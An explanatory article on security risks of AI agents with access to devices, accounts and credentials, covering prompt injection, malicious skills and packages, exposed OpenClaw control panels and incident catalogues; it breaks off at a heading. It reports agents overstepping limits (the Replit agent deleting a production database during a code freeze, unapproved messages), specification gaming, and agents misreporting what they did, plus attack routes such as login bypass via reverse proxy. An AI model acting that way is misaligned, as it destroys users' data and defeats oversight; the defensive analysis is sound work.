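# Security risks of AI agents with deep access to devices, accounts and credentials

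## How agents get access to devices, accounts and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects which tools to call and acts on the results. It can run a command, edit a file, send an email or change a setting in a cloud account, usually with the permissions of the person who started it, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions returns text and leaves any action to a person. The security risks follow from this access. Intruders may reach an agent that its owner left open to the internet. Passwords and keys may leak through the agent, and software that the owner adds to it may be malicious. An agent may also delete or overwrite data during an ordinary task, even without an attacker.

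Coding agents are the most common kind. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and Gemini CLI (from Google) can work directly on files on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such products have millions of users, and that people also use local agents for system administration, data analysis and everyday computing.

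### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer opens an agent in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run the tests itself. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the model's tool calls and may block them or ask the user first.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness handles a user's request. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions to the model, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions the user keeps on file, and the name of the current folder. The user's request comes last. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message to the user or a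 tool call (a structured request such as "run this command in this folder").

Here the first reply would probably be a call to run the test suite. The harness runs the tests, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the error messages, so the next call might be a search for the source file they mention. Calls to read that file, edit it and rerun the tests follow in the same way. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

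A single request can set off many of these rounds. Bolin writes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, and Zhong and colleagues describe sessions of hundreds of iterations. In sessions this long, the text can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum it can process at once. The harness then replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If a user's instruction to "leave the archive folder alone" is lost this way, the agent still has technical permission to change the folder.

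### Why a local agent can do what its user can do

A tool call takes effect only when the harness, an ordinary program that the user started, carries it out. Common operating systems attach file permissions to user accounts. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), a paper on access control, explains that programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep a current list of what each running copy may access, so these systems treat every program as the user who runs it. When the harness opens a file, the operating system checks whether the user may open it, regardless of whether the user or a language model chose the file.

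An agent's access depends on the tool it uses. Harnesses supply built-in tools for common operations such as reading, editing and searching files. The harness's own code performs these operations, so it can check a file's location and refuse access. Harnesses also supply a shell tool, which passes a line of text to the computer's command interpreter and can start any program that the user could start. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

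In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before its file tools read or write outside the folder where the user launched it. But Anthropic describes this boundary as a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* similarly warns that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, so a shell command can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the same machine.

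A harness could block access to everything outside the project, but much legitimate work would then fail. Zhong and colleagues point out that programs read configuration files from the user's home folder, package managers write to shared folders, and people often work across several projects at once.

Anthropic also offers cloud sessions, each in an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the company manages. The user's GitHub credentials never enter that machine; a separate server adds them to outgoing requests. A local agent's broad access therefore comes from running on the developer's own computer, and developers accept it largely because their files and tools are already there.

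### The credentials within reach

A user account holds documents as well as credentials for signing in to other systems. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, so access to one laptop can lead to access to a company's servers. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the credentials that agents handle into nine types. The table covers the types that matter most for a local agent.

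| Credential | What it opens |
|---|---|
| API key or cloud key | A paid service or a cloud account, in the owner's name. A cloud key with broad rights can create or delete servers and stored data. |
| Access token | The part of an account that the owner agreed to share with a program, such as code repositories on GitHub or files at Google. |
| SSH private key | A login on remote computers, and often the right to change code repositories. |
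| Database password or connection string | The records in a database, with whatever rights that database user has. |
| Saved browser sign-in (session cookie) | A website as the user sees it after signing in, usually without a new request for the password. |
| Cryptocurrency wallet key | The funds in the wallet, including the power to send them away. |

Many credentials are stored in settings files in the project or home folder, or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program as it starts. Programs look for credentials in these places, so an agent can use one without the secret ever appearing in its prompt. For example, when the agent runs a command to upload code, the upload program finds the SSH key by itself.

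In other cases the secret does enter the prompt. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the usual points of entry, including source files, tool definitions, the configuration of outside services and chat messages into which users paste keys. They warn that anything in the prompt may be copied into the conversation history, logs and code that the agent writes. Such copies are dangerous because a long-lived token works on any machine for anyone who has it.

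Kenney and colleagues work at Corvic AI, which makes a vault for such credentials, so they have a commercial interest in recommending one. In their design, the model names a connection and a trusted component outside the agent attaches the key. They concede that an agent holding no secret can still carry out a destructive operation if the credential behind the connection allows it. Hiding the key protects it from theft, but limiting what the agent can do with it requires a credential with fewer rights.

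### Skills, MCP servers and packages

Users rarely run an agent as it came. They add to it, and what they add often works with the same access.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. For example, a skill might explain how to produce a company's monthly report and include a script that fetches the figures. The harness places the instructions in the prompt, the model follows them, and the scripts run on the user's machine. Chen and colleagues stress that many skill systems run in the user's local environment, where a skill can read environment variables and credential files and use the network without separate permission for any of these. On 12 February 2026, they counted 170,226 current and past skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP.

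An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A server might let an agent search a company's tickets or query its database, and it often holds its own credential to do so. The harness has less control over MCP servers than over its own tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change the list of tools it offers during a session. Anthropic advises people to write their own servers or use ones from providers they trust. It checks the entries in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any server.

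Packages, the ready-made software components that other people publish, are the oldest of these additions. Nearly all software relies on them, and an agent that builds a project will fetch and run them. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious component whose build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the user's command-line settings. An approval prompt would show only the ordinary build command that the agent issued. Human programmers have run the same risk for years, but an agent works faster and may install a component that no person has looked at.

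### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of where it runs, without a separate grant for each use. The concept was established in computer security long before language models. It resembles an office cleaner's badge that opens every door in the building. The cleaner doesn't choose a key or give a reason, and each door opens because of who is standing in front of it. Miller and colleagues use nearly the same analogy, a world of doors without keys, and give Unix file permissions as an example. A Unix program asks for a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

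In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Under this rule, known as least privilege, a cleaner assigned to the third floor for one evening would get a badge that opens only that floor, and only for that evening. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accident or error, so the rule is as useful against an honest cleaner's mistake as against a thief.

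Suppose a visitor without a badge leaves a note on a desk asking for the archive boxes to be taken to the loading bay, and the cleaner, who has access to the archive, takes them there. The cleaner has become a confused deputy, someone who uses their authority on behalf of a person who has none.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own folder so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same folder. A user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources,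 the user and its own special permission, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. He also observed that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

A local agent has the ambient authority of the user's account, which is nearly always more than the task needs. It acts on text from several sources, and its next command depends on everything in the prompt so far, including material that neither the user nor the developer wrote. This makes it more worrying than a text editor, which has the same authority but does with a file only what its programmers decided in advance.

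### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction and follows it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This can happen because models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make the attack harder by training a model to give more weight to some parts of the prompt, but David C doubts that anyone will eliminate it and calls such systems "inherently confusable". In an agent, web pages, emails and files enter the prompt as tool results, and an agent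 that follows an instruction hidden in one of them may do so with full access to the user's account.

### The usual guardrails

Harnesses place checks between the model's tool call and the machine. Rules on built-in tools allow a file read or write, refuse it, or refer it to the user, depending on the file's location. Filters compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns before the harness runs it. Sandboxes use the operating system to restrict which files, and often which network addresses, a running command can reach. Approval prompts pause the loop until the user accepts or rejects an action.

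These checks limit an agent's access but don't remove it. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only to the working folder but read most of the computer, so credential files elsewhere may be readable unless the user blocks them. The sandbox also doesn't cover built-in tools or MCP servers. To contain those too, Anthropic recommends running the entire agent inside an isolated environment.

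People are becoming less involved in approving what agents do. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Many agents also offer an unattended mode, often called "YOLO mode", in which they act without asking for approval. Zhong and colleagues attribute its appeal to the approval prompts, which interrupt work so often that people either turn them off or approve everything without reading it.

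## What can go wrong, who causes it, and what the incident record shows

A threat model describes what the owner of a system could lose, what could cause the loss, and what would make it larger. An agent with its user's permissions puts nearly everything the user can access at risk. Security specialists group most of these risks under three properties of data. Data lose confidentiality when they reach someone who should not have them, for example when an agent pastes customers' names into a public web page. They lose integrity when something changes them wrongly, and availability when the people who need them cannot get them, for example because a database is gone or a server is down. Money and accounts are also at risk. An agent that can sign payments may send money to the wrong person, and an agent with a saved browser sign-in can buy things, post or write to colleagues in the user's name.

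### Attackers, components and the agent's own errors

Harm can start with an outside attacker, with a compromised component (a package, skill, extension or tool that is malicious or became so after release), or with the agent's own error. These sources can combine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical organisation whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save staff trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The organisation discovers this late because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

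The same guidance gives an example with no attacker. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting a goal as stated in a way that defeats its purpose.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also treats harm without an attacker as a security matter. Alongside hostile data and models with planted backdoors, it lists the risk that an uncompromised model's behaviour may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Princeton's reply, *RFC AI Agent Security*, objects that this is too narrow, because agents can behave differently each time they run, even on identical input. Its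 example is an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, and so enforces the airline's policy unreliably whatever its objectives are.

### What makes the harm larger

According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce, and organisations often grant too many at the design stage. One of its examples is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

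Speed also adds to the damage. The guidance warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so that a mistake or an attack goes unnoticed while it is under way.

The damage also grows when an agent can take a consequential action without first passing an independent check, such as a person's approval or a rule in the harness. A check that runs only once can also fail. In another of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent is authorised at start-up and keeps relying on that authorisation, so an attacker who later compromises one component can use account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

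Suppose an agent mistakes one folder for another and tries to delete it. If the agent can write only to a scratch folder, the mistake does little harm. If it can write to the company's shared drive, the loss may be serious, but a person who sees the full path in an approval prompt can still refuse. If the agent runs unattended with the same access, it will have deleted the folder, and perhaps several others, before anyone looks.

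The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many developers are much less strict with coding agents, which typically run with the developer's full permissions. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the replies to NIST and found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

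### Frameworks built around attackers

Security teams often use published lists of threats when planning. Two prominent ones for agents come from OWASP, a community project known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's list in December 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) later sorted hundreds of incidents by the list's categories and specified the evidence each category requires. The table summarizes these rules.

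| OWASP category | What has to have happened |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects what the agent is trying to do. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone or something abuses credentials, identity or inherited permissions. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A skill, package, server or other component is hostile or compromised. |
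| Unexpected code execution | A command runs where no command should have been able to run. |
| Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects what the agent does later. |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts a message between agents. |
| Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows. |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step. |
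| Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its function or authorised scope. |

Several of these can happen without an attacker, most clearly tool misuse, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. OWASP's example of a rogue agent involved no attacker: in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live production database during a code freeze. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission.

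MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, updated since) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under 16 tactics and begins each tactic's description with what "the adversary is" doing. The Impact tactic includes the destruction of data, but only by an adversary, so the Replit deletion does not fit naturally in the catalogue. ATLAS focuses on adversaries because MITRE builds it from observed attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers. Its coverage of agents has grown quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with agents and language models as a major focus.

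Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) objects that such frameworks, including an earlier OWASP guide and Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, underplay harm without an attacker. It points out that all seven failure modes in Microsoft's 2026 update involve an attacker. It acknowledges OWASP's rogue-agents category but says that incidents like Replit's remain edge cases in a model built around adversaries. Cyera, a data-security company, published the article to promote a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if readers agree.

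The objection applies less to OWASP's top ten, which has several categories that could include such incidents, than to ATLAS, which has none. An organisation can reasonably use ATLAS to prepare for attacks, but it would need something else to prepare for accidents, such as an agent running its tests against the wrong database. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both OWASP's work and ATLAS for threat modelling, and its own chapter on agents' behaviour covers accidents that ATLAS leaves out.

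Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that most safety benchmarks, the standard tests for agents, check whether an agent will help with crimes such as harassment but overlook harm to the agent's own deployer. One safety system they tested caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of the usual kind, but only 4 of 27 tasks in which an injected instruction turned the agent against its owner. Those 27 tasks involve an attacker, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm to owners agents cause by themselves.

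### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry from public disclosures from 2022 to 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates. Each record needs a source that the researchers could open and a verbatim quotation supporting it. These requirements establish that someone made the claim, but not that every detail is true.

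The registry records how an event became public separately from whether it harmed anyone. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. The registry lists this attack, known as EchoLeak, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, whereas it counts the Replit deletion as real harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
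|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

The largest group of records comes from responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a weakness to the vendor, but these records include almost no documented harm. Of the 184 cases of real harm, 179 are split almost evenly between attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker involved.

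The near-equality is partly due to the registry's wide scope, which includes physical machines that run on non-generative software. These machines account for many of the 92 safety failures. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, which makes them closer to the agents that run commands and send mail. Of these records, 81 involve real harm. Attacks in the wild account for 44 of the 81, and failures without an adversary account for 34, or about two-fifths.

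### Why the counts are not failure rates

The registry doesn't contain enough information to calculate a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. It includes only some of the failures and doesn't count the occasions. Two products with ten records each could have very different failure rates if people use one a thousand times as often as the other.

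The records are also not a representative sample. An agent that almost deletes a database seldom makes the news, so most of the errors that become public are ones that did damage. The 87 harmful cases among 92 safety failures therefore don't show that agents' errors nearly always do damage. Researchers also try to report vulnerabilities before criminals find them, so finding only 2 harmful cases among 199 disclosures doesn't mean the vulnerabilities were harmless.

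The share of records with real harm depends heavily on who publishes them. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Excluding that site raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A record may also cover either one victim or a campaign with thousands.

Raw harm rates can mislead about the danger of autonomy because the records for each level come from different sources. Within the same 336 records, the share with real harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But the records on assistants come mostly from researchers' disclosures, which rarely involve harm, while many of those on autonomous systems come from attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure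 routes, the shares were 42% for assistants, 45% for fully autonomous systems, and 41% and 34% for the intermediate levels. Some of those figures rest on only one or two records. The registry data therefore don't establish whether autonomy is dangerous or safe.

The registry is more useful for checking what tests leave out. InjecAgent, a widely used benchmark, has 1,054 cases, and in every one an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's output. An agent could therefore pass them all and still make the kind of mistake behind the 92 safety failures. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review does not measure how often two people would agree independently.

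For Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started from 7,246 public reports, verified 344 as relevant to businesses, and found no attacker in 188. They used a language model to clean and group the reports, then reviewed them manually. Their three categories for the 188 cases add up to 218, with no explanation of any overlap, and the text gives 65 deletions where the chart gives 69. The count supports the view that harm without an attacker is common among public reports, but it is not precise enough to show how common.

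### ROGUE-AI's catalogue of incidents

Incident catalogues record that an agent caused harm and usually repeat somebody's explanation without testing it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) set out to test such explanations by experiment in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their project, ROGUE-AI, published in November 2026, combines a catalogue of incidents with offline reconstructions of many of them.

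The catalogue covers 253 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which a language-model agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Checking each record against the most detailed source that could be opened led to corrections in 76 of them, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. In two cases the source contradicted the report. For instance, one headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

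After verification, 199 incidents qualified for replication. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on the market, 76 of them using prompt injection. Another 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The remaining 72 caused harm in the wild. Of those, 62 had no attacker, 2 were prompt injection, and 8 involved an attacker using some other means.

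Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents. The most common cause was a wrong target, such as the wrong database, folder, recipient or amount (23 incidents), followed by unchecked authority (21). Wang and colleagues use "unchecked authority" for cases where an agent did roughly what its user asked but took a high-impact step that an organisation would normally make a person confirm. Language models assigned these labels, so the researchers had another model relabel the 72 incidents without seeing the first results. Its labels matched the original ones in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker.

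Harm without an attacker makes up a much larger share of ROGUE-AI's cases than of the registry's, where it accounts for 34 of 81 comparable cases. The rules for inclusion probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out incidents in which a malicious owner directed the agent, and it keeps campaigns from threat reports separate from harm in the wild. The registry includes agents operated by adversaries, and its records go back to 2022. Both catalogues may also undercount data theft, because copying data leaves the original in place and the victim may never find out, whereas someone will probably notice a missing database eventually.

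Both catalogues show a wide gap between the attacks that researchers demonstrate and the harm that people report. ROGUE-AI's catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less over the same period, from 50 to 59. More people used agents in 2026, and journalists reported on agents more, so the rise does not show that agents became more error-prone.

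### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

An agent might delete a database because the model was careless, its permissions were too broad or the task was badly worded, and each cause needs a different fix. Incident reports generally name one cause. To test whether that cause is right, Wang and colleagues build two copies of the situation. The incident copy contains the hazard, which is the feature of the environment that made a normal step harmful. The matched control is the same but without the hazard.

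In their version of the Replit incident, the agent finds a small software project under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. A natural way to check a repair is to run the project's tests. In the incident copy, the tests use the same database as the live site and recreate one of its tables, so running them wipes 1,206 production records. In the control copy, the agent has the same reason to run the tests, but they use a temporary database and leave the production records intact.

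The comparison can be written as a difference between two probabilities. Let H be the hazard and h the harm. For a given model,

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(not H))

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when they remove it. The "do" notation means that they set the condition themselves. In ordinary records, projects with a shared database might also have careless owners or vague instructions, so nobody could tell which factor mattered. The experiment changes only the hazard, so a τ above zero is evidence that the hazard causes harm.

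The estimate of τ is the share of incident runs that ended in harm minus the share of control runs that did. Across all replications, the model GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 incident runs (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%). The difference is about 17.7 percentage points.

The two copies must differ only in the hazard for the method to work. Before the main runs, a scripted agent that behaves recklessly must cause harm in the incident copy and none in the control, which shows that the harm is possible and that it needs the hazard. Software compares the files, tools and prompts of the two copies. A model from a different vendor than the builder's then checks that ordinary work on the task would lead to the hazard, and that the builder added no pressure or hint missing from the original report. After each run, a program inspects the files, database rows or sent messages to decide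 whether harm occurred. The agent's own description of its actions does not count, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually three times per condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident runs and in at most 1% of control runs. In the Replit replication, the models wiped the production records in about half of the incident runs and in none of the 15 control runs. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna did not wipe the records in any of 60 further runs.

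The range of 18% to 33% measures how often an agent makes the reported mistake when the conditions for it are present. Every incident run contains a hazard that has already caused trouble somewhere, while most working sessions presumably contain none, so the range is not the chance that an agent will do harm on a normal working day.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of incident runs on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same replications. The other 45 replications produced no result for Sonnet 5.5, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a set-up error.

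ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but it counts a replication as reproduced if even one incident run ends in harm. In the main runs, at least one of the five models reproduced the harm in 57 replications (53%). Only 32 of those 57 passed the paper's statistical test for a difference from the control.

The other 51 went through a second stage. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, reproduced 23 without any change. Another 16 reproduced after changes. The researchers allowed only three kinds: removing something that wasn't in the report, restoring a detail that was, or giving the agent more turns. They made the same changes to the controls. The remaining 12 never reproduced. The 89% therefore shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible for some model under some faithful version of the circumstances, but it is much weaker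 evidence of how many the five main models would repeat.

These results rely on incomplete public reports. Nobody knows how many incidents companies did not disclose, and reports often omit the system prompt or the conversation that led up to the harm, so the builders of the replications had to reconstruct or leave out part of the context. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only 6 had the same result in both versions, meaning the incident repeated in both or in neither. In 7 of the replications that reproduced the incident, every control differed from the incident copy in something besides the hazard, which may explain part of the difference in harm.

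The settings were also simulated, and nearly all the tests used one agent loop that the researchers wrote themselves. The researchers ran only ten replications in shipped products, all of destructive actions. A commercial harness has its own instructions, tools and approval prompts, so the rate for a real product could be higher or lower.

### Harm with and without an attacker

The table uses the same runs to compare situations with and without an attacker. It shows the share of incident runs that ended in harm. The two right-hand columns cover subsets defined by cause, and a few replications with two causes count in both.

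| Model | No attacker (48 replications) | Any attacker (60) | Untrusted instructions, mainly prompt injection (43) | Compromised components (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

All five models caused harm more often without an attacker than under prompt injection. The gap is wide for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did no harm in 138 prompt-injection runs, and only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When all types of attack are counted together, only GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm more often without an attacker, while the other three models did so more often under attack. Compromised components raise the combined rate because they led to harm in about half to three-quarters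 of runs.

The low rates for prompt injection partly reflect which attacks the researchers replayed. Twelve of the replications rebuilt published exploits against real products, such as EchoLeak, and the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs of these. In most of the runs with logs, the injected text reached the model, so the models generally read it but did not act on it. However, 5 of the 8 exploits rerun in the second stage worked against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Newer models seem better at resisting these particular attacks.

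A real attacker, however, can rewrite a failed injection and try again, while a replication only replays one that is already public. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle a new attack written against them. A shared database doesn't adapt to the agent as an attacker can, but agents in these runs still did harm in a fifth to nearly a third of cases with no one working against them. Defences that look for injected instructions would find nothing to block in those runs, because the only instructions came from the user and the harness.

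## Agents that strangers can reach over the internet

An agent's control panel is usually a web page where the owner chats with the agent, connects accounts and changes settings. An intruder who can open the panel can give the agent instructions directly, because the panel accepts them as the owner's. Prompt injection is less direct, since it works only if the agent reads the attacker's text and the model follows it. An agent installation that anyone can reach from the public internet is called an exposed instance.

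Most of the public evidence concerns OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It connects to email, calendars and chat apps, runs commands, and reads and writes files. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable systems, reports that the number of visible instances grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January 2026.

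### How a control panel becomes public

A program that accepts network connections listens on an address and a port (a numbered entry point). If it listens only on the computer's local address, often called localhost, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it listens on all the computer's addresses, other machines can connect too. On a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, that includes any machine on the internet.

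OpenClaw's gateway listens for connections, serves the control panel and links the agent's other parts. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) warns that an intruder who compromises the gateway gains access to every component it links.

Published accounts disagree about which addresses OpenClaw listens on by default. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, which reports on scans by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, says it listens on all addresses, while Censys describes the default as local only. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* documentation supports Censys for ordinary installations. But when OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container (an isolated environment for one program), it listens on all addresses, because traffic forwarded into the container could not otherwise reach it. OpenClaw's *Security* describes this exception as deliberate.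 SecurityScorecard's claim may therefore be true of containers and wrong for ordinary installations, although the current documentation doesn't show how every version behaved in January.

An agent that listens on all addresses inside a container can be reached from the internet only if the operator also opens a route to it. Operators may not realise how far that route extends. Docker, a common container system, handles forwarded traffic separately from some of the computer's ordinary firewall rules, so a port that the operator believes is closed may be open.

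A reachable panel can still require a password or an access token. OpenClaw now requires one by default, generates a token during setup, and will not start on a non-local address without authentication. In early 2026, however, Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* reported that researchers from SlowMist and other security firms had found many panels open to the internet without a password. Censys found that most of the instances it could see required a token. Both findings can be true, since even a small share of 21,000 instances would be many open panels.

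The shared token for the web interface of OpenClaw's gateway needs as much protection as the interface itself, because anyone who obtains it has the owner's full powers. OpenClaw's documentation describes this kind of access as "all-or-nothing". An operator who wants to give a colleague limited access has to use a different sign-in method or run a separate gateway.

The third way in is through a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from outside and passes them to another program. Operators often put one in front of a service so that they can reach it remotely. OpenClaw's gateway trusted connections from its own machine, and a proxy on that machine made every outside request look local, so strangers could bypass the login. This was a form of ambient authority, because the gateway granted access according to where a connection came from.

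OpenClaw's gateway no longer treats a connection as local if it detects traffic forwarded from a proxy that the operator hasn't listed as trusted. But GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), an advisory from 26 March, describes a later flaw in which an outside request with forged forwarding information could appear local even when the operator had set up a trusted proxy.

Access failures of this sort are a large part of OpenClaw's security record. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) classified the weaknesses in reports about the agent and found that 35.3% were access problems and 16.7% were injection. But the access category is broad and includes agents that exceeded their permissions without any intruder, such as one that sent Discord and Instagram messages its owner hadn't approved.

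### OpenClaw in early 2026

On 25 January, while the project was still called Clawdbot, a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. According to MITRE (2026), which later investigated the case, the researcher could read credentials for a variety of connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher then used the chat window to make the agent run its skills and obtained root access in the container. Root access gave the researcher full control of the container, though not necessarily of the computer running it.

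An agent left open to the internet can leak passwords, as ordinary services can, but it will also carry out a stranger's requests. MITRE considers the case unusual because this exposure could lead to a complete takeover of the agent.

Tenable warns that an intruder could exploit private conversation histories, which MITRE doesn't mention in its account of the exposed panels. Tenable also warns that OpenClaw kept access tokens, user profiles and the agent's memories in unencrypted files. Techzine adds that an intruder could send messages in the owner's name on WhatsApp or Telegram, take over signed-in browser sessions and empty cryptocurrency wallets. The January case, however, was a researcher's demonstration, and MITRE documents no victim.

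Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name Clawdbot, which its model Claude had inspired. The project became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 29 January. The same day, it released version 2026.1.29, which fixed three serious vulnerabilities, including one in the Mac application and one that let an agent escape from its container.

The third worked without an exposed panel. If an owner opened a malicious web page, the page could connect to the gateway on the owner's machine, change the agent's settings and run commands outside the sandbox. According to MITRE, the attack took milliseconds after a single click. Techzine notes that it worked even against an instance that accepted only local connections. That setting keeps strangers from connecting directly, but the owner's browser is on the same computer, so the gateway also needs to check which web pages may connect to it.

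MITRE's investigation, published on 9 February, also covered a demonstration with a poisoned skill. By then several companies were scanning for OpenClaw, and their counts soon ranged from about 20,000 to well over 100,000.

### Why the counts differ

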